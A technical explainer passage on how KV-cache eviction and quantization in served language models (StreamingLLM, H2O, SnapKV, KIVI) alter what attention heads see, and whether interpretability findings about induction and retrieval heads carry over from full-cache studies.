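# KV-cache eviction and compression in served models, and whether findings about attention heads survive them

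## What is a finding about an attention head, and where does the KV cache come in?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, parts of the model called attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts, have found heads that do recognisable jobs, such as copying a name from earlier in the sentence or finding where the current word last occurred. They studied models that kept a complete record of every past token.

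That record is the key-value cache, or KV cache. With long prompts it can take more memory than the model itself, so engineers shrink it. With eviction, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) permanently deletes the entries of selected tokens while it is still processing a request. With cache quantization, the engine keeps every token's entries but stores them in fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error. Either way, the heads read different data than they did when researchers studied them, so a finding about a head may not carry over.

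### What one head computes

Every head follows the same formula, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture. The head multiplies the vector that represents each token by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token encodes what the head is looking for. The key of a past token determines how well that token matches, and its value holds the content that the head will pass on. Write $q_t$ for the query of the current token, $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ for the number of entries in a key. Then the head computes

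$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i .$$

The left-hand expression is the softmax, which turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three past tokens become weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the output $o_t$ consists mostly of the best-matching token's value. The sums stop at $t$ because the model masks out later tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors, which would hamper training.

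A final matrix maps $o_t$ into the residual stream, the running vector for token $t$ that every head adds to and later layers read from. A head therefore has two parts that researchers can study separately. The queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and the values and output matrix determine what it adds to the stream. Vaswani and colleagues already noted that the heads in their model had clearly learned different tasks.

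### What the engine stores

The key and value of a past token never change, because a token's vector depends only on itself and on earlier tokens. The engine therefore stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes two phases of serving a request. During prefill, the engine reads the whole prompt in one pass or a few, and each attention layer writes the keys and values of all prompt tokens into the cache. During decoding, the engine processes one token per step. It computes the newest token's queries, compares them with every cached key, and adds that token's keys and values to the cache. The engine writes each entry once and reads it at every later step, so the heads can use a past token only through its cached keys and values.

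The size follows from counting. For a model with $L$ layers, $H$ stored key-value heads per layer, $d$ numbers in each key and each value, a context of $n$ tokens and $p$ bytes per number, the cache takes

$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times n \times p \ \text{bytes},$$

where the 2 stands for keys plus values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works this out for Llama-3-70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. It has 80 layers, 8 stored heads per layer and 128 numbers per vector, at 2 bytes each. That makes 327,680 bytes for every token, and 42 GB for a single sequence of 128,000 tokens, about half the memory of an Nvidia H100 accelerator before the engine has loaded any weights. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context and to the number of requests that run at once. Li and colleagues put a hundred concurrent requests of 32,000 tokens on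 such a model at nearly a terabyte. Small models meet the same problem sooner than one might expect: by the measurements in *KVSwap* (2025), the cache of Qwen3-4B reaches 9 GiB with four sequences of 16,000 tokens, against 7.5 GiB for the weights.

The KV cache takes up memory bandwidth as well as capacity. Each decoding step reads the whole cache, so generating an answer of $T$ tokens to a prompt of $S$ tokens requires reading $TS + T(T-1)/2$ token entries in total. Li and colleagues calculate that a 32,000-token answer to a 128,000-token prompt on a 70-billion-parameter model moves about 1.5 petabytes. Eviction and quantization appeal to engineers because they reduce both the bytes stored and the bytes read.

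The $H$ in the formula is smaller than the number of attention heads in most current models. In grouped-query attention, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed in *GQA* (2023), each head in a layer keeps its own query, but the heads in a group share one set of keys and values. On T5-XXL, an older Google model, this sharing cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average task score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Grouped-query attention now predominates, according to *HydraHead* (2026). Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads per layer but only 8 KV heads, each of which is one stored set of keys and values. Without the sharing, the 128,000-token cache would need about 336 GB, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). DeepSeek-V2 goes further and stores a single compressed vector per token and layer in place of separate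 keys and values.

A finding about an attention head names a query head, but the cache consists of KV heads, and several query heads can share one KV head. Methods that evict per head give each KV head its own budget, the number of tokens it may keep. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) sets up the problem this way. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share each KV head, so all eight lose the same tokens at the same time, even if only one of them copies facts from the prompt.

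### How researchers establish what a head does

The standard example of a head with a known function is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of language cannot help. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). After "vintage cars … vintage", it attends to "cars" and makes the model more likely to predict "cars" again. The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. An earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the key of "cars" records that "vintage" came before it, and the query of the second "vintage" matches that key. The induction head therefore needs the cache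 entry for "cars" at that point, but no longer needs the entry for the first "vintage".

To say that a head does prefix matching is to make a claim about where it attends, and researchers test such claims by reading the attention weights. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) feed the model fifty random tokens and then the same fifty again. Their induction score is the average weight that the head places, at each token of the second copy, on the token that followed it in the first copy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Using a similar score, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and a few score close to 1.

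Another example is the retrieval score, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They plant a sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and ask a question that only the needle answers. For each token the model generates in its answer, a head gets credit if its largest attention weight falls on a position inside the needle and the token at that position is the one the model is producing. The retrieval score is the number of needle tokens for which the head gets credit, divided by the length of the needle, so a head credited for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths, and called every head above 0.1 a retrieval head. Between 3 and 6 percent of heads qualified.

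*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score counts only literal copying and can miss heads that support paraphrase or reasoning. The score also depends only on which token receives the most attention. A head that puts 40 percent of its attention on the right token and 45 percent on another gets no credit, while a head that spreads its attention thinly gets full credit if the right token is narrowly ahead. A head can also attend to the token that the model is about to produce without causing the model to produce it.

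Knowing what an attention head does requires knowing what it writes as well as where it attends. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) demonstrates a way to find this out in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary", and a few late heads attend strongly to that name. Wang and colleagues took the internal vector of a name, passed it through a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended to nothing else, and looked at which next tokens the result favoured. For three heads, the name itself was among the top five tokens in over 95 percent of cases, against less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads had the same attention pattern but made the attended name less likely, a difference that attention weights alone would not have shown.

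Neither kind of evidence shows that *the behaviour needs the head*. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the head's output with something uninformative to see what breaks. The crudest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gives noisy results, since later layers may depend on the head's average output, so they and most others now substitute that average. Crosbie and Shutova gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples of letter sequences and asked whether a new one follows the pattern "A B A B". The full model was right 91.3 percent of the time. Ablating the 1 percent of heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy to 59.7 percent, where guessing gives 50. Ablating as many random heads from the same layers left it at 85.9. They also tried a narrower intervention, attention knockout, which leaves the head in place but stops it from attending to the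 tokens that induction would pick out. Accuracy fell to 65.3 percent, so most of the damage came from blocking that one attention pattern. Of the tools in this literature, knockout is closest to what an engine does when it evicts a token.

The meaning of an ablation result depends on which behaviour is measured and which other heads are removed along with the target. Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. The top heads of the two kinds are mostly different, with no overlap in seven of the models, but the scores are correlated, and the strongest induction heads also score fairly high as function-vector heads. When they spared the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy hardly more than removing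 random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th, and induction heads do matter on that measure. Ablation can also understate the importance of heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying.

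Activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is a more controlled intervention. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one component's output, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the component's own, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Patching from a corrupted prompt into an intact one (noising) shows which components the behaviour needs. Patching from the intact prompt into the corrupted one (denoising) shows which components are enough to restore it. The two methods can give different results. If a behaviour requires both head A and head B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either head is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

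The most ambitious claim is that *a set of heads suffices* for a behaviour, and it comes from experiments that restore the behaviour. Wang and colleagues assembled 26 heads into a circuit for the Mary-and-John task. They replaced the output of all other heads with averages taken over sentences about three unrelated names, left the rest of the network unchanged, and found that the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name. But a deliberate search found groups of heads whose removal severely damaged the circuit's performance while the full model could still do the task, so the model had other routes to the answer that could not be seen from the 87 percent figure.

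### Why the served model is a separate case

Olsson and colleagues motivate this work by suggesting that people who understand the structures inside a model may be able to address its safety problems more systematically and anticipate later ones. Anyone who acts on this, for instance by monitoring the heads that fetch a developer's instructions from the start of a conversation, has to rely on the model as served to users, including its cache settings. But the evidence comes from full-cache runs, in which every head can read every past token at the model's normal precision. The sentences in the GPT-2 study are about a dozen words long, too short for any engine to need to evict anything. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result holds for the prompts tested and doesn't support claims about others. The same caution should apply to changes in cache settings, which alter what the heads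 receive even when the prompt stays the same.

Wu and colleagues concluded that retrieval heads need the full KV cache. They also suggested, but did not test, that engines could discard most of the cache belonging to the other 95 percent of heads. When query heads share KV heads, the saving is smaller than it sounds. If 5 percent of query heads are retrieval heads, scattered at random among groups of eight that each share one KV head, about a third of all KV heads serve at least one retrieval head.

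Eviction also affects some kinds of claim more than others. If an engine has evicted a token, no head that reads that part of the cache can attend to it, so the loss shows up immediately in attention scores. A behaviour may come to depend on a head that was redundant with the full cache, or stop depending on one that can no longer attend to its token, so necessity and sufficiency have to be measured again. The test that Wang and colleagues used for what a head writes would not detect the eviction, because it assumes that the head attends perfectly to the name. A head that never reads the name in the served model would still pass with over 95 percent.

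## How does eviction change what a head sees and computes?

The damage eviction does to a head depends on which tokens the engine deletes, and the engine has to choose them before the model has written the answer that may require them. StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV, three of the many proposed rules for this choice, are common baselines in later papers and can leave very different tokens in the cache after the same prompt. Under any rule, the softmax spreads the head's attention over the remaining tokens, so the head's output can change even if its function didn't depend on the deleted ones.

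### How the three rules choose

StreamingLLM ignores both the content of the text and the attention that tokens receive. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, designed it to let a model run on endless text with a cache of fixed size. The engine keeps the first four tokens of the text and a window of the most recent ones. Each new token pushes the oldest token out of the window, and everything between the first four tokens and the window is lost to every head. (The engine also renumbers the positions of the surviving tokens, which matters when someone wants to reproduce the setting.)

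The four opening tokens are kept because keeping only the most recent tokens works badly. When Xiao and colleagues kept only the last 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens was 5,158. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a perfect predictor would score 1. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed entries at the front of the cache, but their content hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks. They reason that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its attention somewhere. In their explanation, the opening tokens are the easiest place during training because every later token can see them.

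To support this, they trained 160-million-parameter models, one with an extra learnable token, the sink, at the start of every training text. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, that model reached a perplexity of 18.01 when the sink was the only opening token kept. Without the sink, its perplexity rose to 1,235, whereas that of an ordinary model of the same size rose only to 27.87 when it lost its opening tokens. Models already in use also vary widely. Losing the opening tokens raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 9.59 to 3,360, but Falcon-7B's only from 12.12 to 17.90.

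H2O (Heavy-Hitter Oracle) uses attention to choose which cached tokens to evict. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) observed that in OPT, an older family of open models from Meta, over 95 percent of attention weights in almost every layer were below one percent of the largest weight for the same query, and that a small set of tokens, the heavy hitters, receives most of the attention over time. H2O therefore keeps a running total of the attention each cached token has received. Once the cache is full, every new token forces one eviction. H2O reserves half of the cache for the most recent tokens and evicts whichever other token has the lowest total. The totals are computed from the compressed cache, so later queries can't add to the total of a deleted token. With 20 percent of the cache, OPT-30B scored 84.0 on COPA, a test of choosing the more plausible cause or effect, against 85.0 with the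 full cache. When that 20 percent held only the most recent tokens, it scored 48.0, about the same as guessing.

*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is aimed at long prompts. After the model has read the whole prompt, the engine uses the last few tokens, called the observation window, to score all the earlier ones. For each head, it adds up the attention from the window's queries to each earlier token, then replaces each total with the highest total among that token and its neighbours (max-pooling). It keeps the window and as many of the highest-scoring earlier tokens as the budget allows. Tokens generated afterwards join the cache, and the engine doesn't repeat the selection.

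The pooling step is meant to keep pieces of text whole. A head might attend strongly to the country code of a phone number and rely on copying from token to token for the remaining digits. Li and colleagues point out that an engine that kept only the highest-scoring token could cause the model to hallucinate the rest of the number.

SnapKV uses the last prompt tokens to choose which tokens each head keeps, based on a measurement by Li and colleagues. They took dialogues with prompts of over 3,000 tokens and answers of over 512, split the end of each prompt into 128-token windows, and compared the tokens each window attended to most with those that mattered during generation. The last window agreed closely with generation throughout the answer. But when they paired the same document with different instructions, the important tokens changed. The tokens a head keeps therefore depend on the question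 at the end of the prompt, and a cache trimmed for one question may lack what a follow-up question needs.

### One prompt under all three rules

A small example shows how much the eviction rules differ. Suppose the prompt "The safe code is 4719. Lunch was late. Code:" is split into twelve tokens: a start marker, then "The", "safe", "code", "is", "4719", ".", "Lunch", "was", "late", "." and "Code:". The cache has room for six tokens, half the prompt. Suppose also that one head retrieves the number. When it processes "Code:" with the full cache, it puts 0.55 of its attention on the start marker, 0.25 on "4719" and 0.02 on each of the other ten tokens. When it processes the eleven earlier tokens, suppose the start marker attracts eight times as much attention as an ordinary word, and "code" attracts three times as much as an ordinary word.

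StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last two. It deletes "is" when the full stop after "4719" arrives, and deletes "4719" when "Lunch" arrives.

H2O reserves three cache slots for recent tokens and three for heavy hitters, so it first evicts a token when the seventh arrives. By then the start marker has received 4.91 in total attention, "code" 0.83, "The" 0.49 and "safe" 0.38, so H2O evicts "safe". After that, each token that leaves the protected recent group has had fewer chances to collect attention than "The", so H2O evicts it next. H2O evicts "4719" when "was" arrives, three tokens before the question.

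SnapKV selects which tokens to keep at the end of the prompt. With an observation window of one token, pooling over three neighbours gives "is" and the full stop the same score as "4719" (0.25), and gives "The" the same score as the start marker (0.55). These five tokens fill the five places not taken by the window.

The table's last column gives the missed mass for a later query with the same attention pattern as "Code:". Missed mass is the share of the head's full-cache attention that goes to tokens that were later evicted.

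| Rule | Surviving tokens | "4719" | Missed mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | start, The, safe, code, ".", Code: | deleted at "Lunch" | 0.35 |
| H2O | start, The, code, late, ".", Code: | deleted at "was" | 0.35 |
| SnapKV | start, The, is, 4719, ".", Code: | kept | 0.12 |

H2O keeps the word "code" and loses the number because a fact that nobody has asked about yet has received little attention. Accumulated attention remains a weak guide to which tokens to keep even when eviction happens only at the end of the prompt. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (Kang and Yoo, 2026) reports a needle test on Qwen2.5-7B with 32 tokens kept per head. SnapKV scored 74.7 and H2O 42.1, against 98.9 with the full cache.

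The example has a single head with its own cache. In a model with grouped-query attention, several query heads share a KV head, so the engine has to keep or evict each token for all of them together. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer, so they share in groups of four. One way to choose which tokens to keep is to average the scores over the group. If the retrieval head puts 0.30 of its attention on a token and the other three heads put none there, the token's average is 0.075, which ranks below any token that all four heads give a weight of 0.10. The engine can then evict the token even though the retrieval head attends to it strongly.

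Research code often avoids this problem. The code that Kang and Yoo used copies the keys and values for every query head before storing them, and each query head keeps its own selection. For a prompt of 7,762 tokens, this increases the uncompressed cache from 0.95 GiB to 3.79 GiB, so an engine built to save memory is unlikely to work this way. When they switched to the shared layout and averaged the scores, results on three tasks changed by 0.34 points or less. But they tested this only with their own method, which postpones eviction and, by their account, barely depends on which tokens it keeps. The test is therefore weak evidence that shared selection is harmless for SnapKV, and it doesn't show how individual heads are affected.

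### When the tokens disappear

Studies can apply the same eviction rule at different times, so two results for "SnapKV" may describe models that lost their tokens at quite different points. The original H2O evicts at most one token at every step, while Kang and Yoo apply it once, at the end of the prompt. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) run SnapKV repeatedly during long chains of reasoning, where the model has generated most of the text in the cache. The cache has a fixed budget plus a small buffer for the newest tokens. Whenever the buffer fills up, the engine scores the older tokens and cuts back to the budget, separately in each layer and KV head.

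When the cache is cut only once, at the end of the prompt, the first output token comes from full attention, because the pass that reads the prompt also produces that token. Kang and Yoo state this outright. Li and colleagues leave it implicit in their code, which selects tokens while the engine processes the prompt and stores them for generation. A test with one-token answers, such as a multiple-choice question, therefore can't detect any effect of SnapKV in this form.

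The surviving entries can also hold information from deleted tokens. While the engine reads the prompt, every head can still attend to every earlier token. Later layers compute their keys and values from what earlier heads fetched, so the entry that layer 20 stores for "4719" may contain information from "code", and it keeps that information after the engine deletes "code". For the same reason, an induction head can still work after the engine deletes the first occurrence of a repeated word. This follows from the order of the computation, but none of the papers on these rules measures how much information survives this way.

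Under StreamingLLM or step-by-step H2O the safeguard is weaker, because the engine may delete a token before later parts of the prompt can attend to it. In the example, the engine has already deleted "4719" when it processes "Code:". The full stop after the number may still hold some information about it, but under H2O the engine has deleted that token too.

An experiment by Kang and Yoo shows how much the timing of eviction can matter. They kept SnapKV's scores but postponed eviction by one step, so that the model produced two answer tokens with the full cache instead of one. On LongBench, a collection of 16 long-document tasks including question answering, summarising and code completion, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.24 with the full cache. With 32 tokens kept per head, it scored 35.85 with ordinary SnapKV and 46.40 with the postponed version. Part of this gain is trivial, since about 11 percent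 of the answers ended within those two tokens, before any eviction. But on a task of summarising government reports, where about 99 percent of the answer follows the eviction, a closely related version that takes its scores from the first answer tokens raised the result from 22.3 to 32.6 with 128 tokens kept per head, compared with 33.8 for the full cache.

Kang and Yoo think the first tokens of the answer determine its direction, so a compressed cache can continue it. They acknowledge that they inferred this from ablations and didn't isolate it. The effect also varies between models. On the older Llama-3-8B with 128 tokens per head, postponing eviction by one step did slightly worse than plain SnapKV, and the gap to the full cache narrowed only when the model wrote many more tokens before eviction. All of these are measurements of behaviour, and they don't show which heads do their work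 in the first two tokens.

### What deletion does to the output

The effect on a single head follows exactly from the softmax. Let $K$ be the set of kept tokens and $E$ the set of evicted ones, and write $m$ for the missed mass:

$$m = \sum_{i \in E} a_i, \qquad o = \sum_{i \in K} a_i v_i + \sum_{i \in E} a_i v_i .$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the full-cache weight and the value of token $i$, and $o$ is the full-cache output. For a given query, eviction doesn't alter the match scores of the kept tokens. It only removes the evicted tokens' terms from the sum by which the softmax divides, and that sum shrinks to $1-m$ of its former size. The new weight of each kept token is therefore

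$$a_i' = \frac{a_i}{1-m},$$

and the head now outputs $\tilde o = \sum_{i \in K} a_i' v_i$. Let $\bar v_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in E} a_i v_i$ be the average of the evicted values, weighted by the attention they would have received. Substituting both into the expression for $o$ gives

$$o = (1-m)\,\tilde o + m\,\bar v_E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde o - o = m\,(\tilde o - \bar v_E).$$

Kang and Yoo use the same decomposition. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (Geh, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes it in terms of probability. The weights are a probability distribution over tokens, the output is the expected value under that distribution, and eviction conditions the distribution on the token being one the engine kept.

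The error is the missed mass multiplied by the difference between what the head now outputs and what the evicted tokens would have contributed on average. A large missed mass therefore does little harm if the evicted values resemble the kept ones, as they might in repetitive text, but a small one can remove the answer if a single evicted token held it.

Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on a sink, 0.30 on the token with the answer (the target), and 0.05 on each of two other tokens. We measure its output only by how strongly it pushes the model towards the right next token. In that direction, the target's value vector has a component of 10, those of the two other tokens have 1 each, and the sink's has 0.

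| | Full cache | Target evicted | Sink evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the sink | 0.60 | 0.857 | – |
| Weight on the target | 0.30 | – | 0.75 |
| Weight on each other token | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.125 |
| Missed mass | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Output towards the right token | 3.1 | 0.14 | 7.75 |

Evicting the target cuts the head's output from 3.1 to 0.143. Evicting the sink leaves the target in place but multiplies its weight by 2.5, which raises the output to 7.75. The formula recovers the full-cache output in both cases: 0.70 × 0.143 + 0.30 × 10 = 3.1 when the target is evicted, and 0.40 × 7.75 + 0.60 × 0 = 3.1 when the sink is evicted.

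Evicting the attention sink is worse for a head with nothing relevant to fetch. Suppose the head puts 0.90 of its attention on the sink, whose value is 0, and 0.05 on each of two irrelevant tokens, whose values are 1. Its output is 0.1. Without the sink, each irrelevant token gets a weight of 0.5 and the output rises tenfold, to 1.0. The head was in effect switched off, and now it writes the average of the remaining tokens' values. This would explain why StreamingLLM needs to keep the opening tokens. Xiao and colleagues found heavy attention to the first token across heads in all but the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B, so losing it would disturb most heads at once.

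Eviction leaves the ratios between the kept weights unchanged, so a kept token that had twice the weight of another still does. An attention map from the compressed model can therefore look normal, with the same tokens standing out, even though every weight in it is too large. A token can also rise in rank just because eviction removed the tokens above it. Wu and colleagues count a head as retrieving only if its largest weight falls on the needle. The head in the table fails this test with the full cache, because the sink has the largest weight. It passes once the engine evicts the sink, although its query and the needle's key and value haven't changed.

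Zhan, Chen and Shang (2026) emphasise in *ResKV* that missed mass can also build up from tokens that look negligible individually. Suppose a head attends to 5,000 tokens, with a weight of 0.1 on the top token and 0.0001 on each of 4,750 others. By the criterion that Zhang and colleagues applied to OPT, 95 percent of its weights are negligible, but together they hold 47.5 percent of the attention. Whether a head can do without 95 percent of its tokens depends on whether it retrieves one item or gathers a little from everywhere, which the count of small weights doesn't show.

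The exact formula covers one head, one step and one query. Weights in the next layer also change because their queries come from a residual stream that already contains the errors, so even a head that has lost no relevant entries may have a different query. Geh and colleagues add that these errors carry over into later tokens. When eviction happens after the prompt has been processed, the surviving prompt entries are the same as in the full-cache model. The errors enter through the new tokens, whose queries, keys and values all depend on the outputs of heads with evicted entries.

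Geh and colleagues prove that choosing the tokens that minimize the error is hard. Even when the engine knows the query, deciding whether some subset of a given size reproduces the head's output within a given error is NP-complete (no known method solves every case efficiently). In practice, the engine must choose before it sees the queries that matter. The selection rules are therefore all guesses, and if a rule keeps the highest-scoring tokens, the head's output can drift arbitrarily far from its output with the full cache.

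### Eviction, knockout and whole-head ablation

Attention knockout, which Crosbie and Shutova used on induction heads, blocks a head from attending to chosen tokens. If it removes their match scores before the softmax, the head computes exactly what it would after those tokens were evicted, because masking and eviction both drop them from the softmax sum. If it instead sets their weights to zero after the softmax, the other weights don't grow. The difference is small for the target in the table, where the output is 0.1 instead of 0.14, but large for the sink, where zeroing the weight leaves the output at 3.1 and eviction raises it to 7.75. A researcher who zeroed the sink's weight after the softmax would therefore conclude that the sink is dispensable.

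Attention knockout and eviction share this computation but differ in scope. A researcher running a knockout experiment blocks a few heads from attending to the tokens they are hypothesized to need, and leaves the rest of the model alone. A serving engine applies its eviction rule to every KV head in every layer, and each of the 256 KV heads in Llama-3.1-8B has its own selection of tokens. The selection changes with the prompt and stays in effect for the rest of the answer. A knockout result for one head therefore shows what happens when that head loses its token and all others keep theirs. In the served model, other heads that could have compensated may or may not have lost the same token.

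Whole-head ablation is a poorer stand-in for eviction. It can overstate the loss because it removes everything the head does, whereas after eviction the head still works with the remaining tokens. It can also understate the loss. In the example, evicting the sink raises the head's output from 3.1 to 7.75, while zero ablation lowers it to 0 and mean ablation replaces it with an ordinary value. A model that performs well with a head ablated may therefore still do badly when that head's sink is evicted, because the head then writes something unusually strong. Ablating one query head also leaves the others that share its KV head intact, whereas eviction affects them all.

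### How much attention real heads lose

The best direct measurement comes from Kang and Yoo, who ran Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench with the full cache and recorded its queries, keys and values as it generated answers. They then worked out offline which tokens SnapKV would have evicted and how much of the real queries' attention went to those tokens. With 128 tokens kept per head, SnapKV missed 16.7 percent of the attention on average over examples, layers and heads. The median was 9.4 percent and the 90th percentile was 43 percent. They cut prompts to at most 7,500 tokens, so 128 tokens are about 1.7 percent of the longest prompts and roughly a tenth of those in the task with the shortest prompts.

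By the formula for the new weights, each kept weight grows by a factor of 1.10 in the median case, 1.20 in the mean case, and 1.75 at the 90th percentile. The median case keeps less than a fiftieth of a long prompt and loses only a tenth of the attention, which confirms that attention is concentrated. But one case in ten loses 43 percent or more, and a researcher with a claim about a particular head needs to know whether that head loses this much. The published summary pools all heads, so it doesn't show whether retrieval heads, which attend sharply to a few tokens, do better or worse than the rest. The figures also appear to come from the layout in which each query head selects its own tokens. Where four heads must share the same 128 tokens, the missed mass is probably higher.

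Better selection would recover only part of the loss. Kang and Yoo calculated the result for an oracle that knew the real queries in advance and kept the 128 tokens with the most attention. It would miss 31.8 percent less attention mass than SnapKV, but still about 11 percent of the total. Most of the loss on this measure therefore comes from the size of the budget. The attention SnapKV's selection misses within the observation window partly predicts what it misses later, during the answer, with a correlation of 0.72.

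Missed mass is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Kang and Yoo tried to repair SnapKV's cache by adding entries that stand for clusters of evicted tokens. This recovered 35.7 percent of the missing attention, but the LongBench score fell by 0.48 points. An averaged entry can receive the right share of attention, which brings the other weights closer to normal, without containing any particular name or number. When they removed SnapKV's pooling step in another trial, missed mass fell by 11.5 percent, but the score also fell by 1.73 points, though this score comes from only three tasks with 50 prompts each. The tokens SnapKV keeps form unbroken runs that average 10.4 tokens with pooling and 1.8 without it, and a head that has to copy out a name needs the whole run. A head can therefore have low missed mass and still lose the one token on which a claim about it depends, such as the third digit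 of the safe code.

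## What does storing the cache at low precision do to attention?

Under cache quantization, a head can still attend to every digit of the safe code, and its missed mass is zero. But rounding the keys changes their match scores, so quantization can change the ratio between two tokens' attention weights. Eviction preserves that ratio for the tokens it keeps. Quantization can also make the content that the head copies less accurate.

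### Scales and oversized channels

Engines normally store each number in the cache as a 16-bit floating-point value. A quantizer with $B$ bits replaces it with one of $2^B$ levels. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, use the simplest recipe. For a group of numbers, it takes the smallest value as the zero-point $z$, computes a step size or scale $s$, and rounds each number $x$ to the nearest step:

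$$s = \frac{\max - \min}{2^B-1}, \qquad Q(x) = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x-z}{s}\right), \qquad x' = s\,Q(x) + z .$$

The engine stores the integer $Q(x)$ and reconstructs $x'$ when a head reads the entry, with an error of at most half a step. Two bits give four levels, so numbers between −1 and 1 become −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1.

The step between levels depends on which numbers share a scale. An engine can use one scale for a whole tensor, such as all the keys of a layer, one for each token, or one for each channel, meaning one of the 128 or so positions in a key vector. If a token's key has the entries 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 20, and the token has a single 2-bit scale, the levels are −0.4, 6.4, 13.2 and 20, so the first three entries all become −0.4. If each channel has its own scale across tokens instead, a large channel that ranges from 19 to 21 has levels 0.67 apart, and so does an ordinary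 channel that ranges from −1 to 1.

Liu and colleagues found that a few fixed channels hold very large numbers in the keys of Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B, but found no such pattern in the values. According to *PatternKV* (2025), these channels come from the model rather than the prompt, since they already stand out when the model receives only a token's embedding, without context. Much of the resolution they take up is wasted, because a channel that is close to 20 for every token adds nearly the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels any shift that all scores share.

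Values need one scale per token, whereas keys need one per channel. On Llama-2-13B, Liu and colleagues measured a relative error in the attention weights of 47.0 when keys had per-token scales and 9.6 when they had per-channel scales. For values, per-channel scales reproduced the stored numbers slightly better (an error of 3.73 against 4.57), but the error in the head's output was 49.89, against 3.55 with per-token scales. They explain that attention concentrates on a few tokens, and per-token scales prevent an outlier in an unimportant token from widening the quantization step for an important one.

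### KIVI, FP8 and TurboQuant

KIVI, the method that Liu and colleagues built on these measurements, quantizes keys per channel and values per token to 2 bits, in groups of 32 numbers. A per-channel group of keys spans 32 tokens, so the engine keeps up to 128 recent tokens at 16 bits until it has enough to fill a group. This window also improves accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-2-13B scored 22.7 with the 16-bit cache, 12.2 when the engine quantized every token to 2 bits, and 20.8 with the window.

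Because of the window, the precision a head gets depends on how far back it attends. A head that reads the preceding token gets exact keys and values, while a head that retrieves a fact from thousands of tokens back gets rounded ones. KIVI also passes exact keys and values between layers while the model processes the prompt, so the first output token comes from exact attention, as it does with SnapKV. Liu and colleagues therefore avoid benchmarks with one-token answers.

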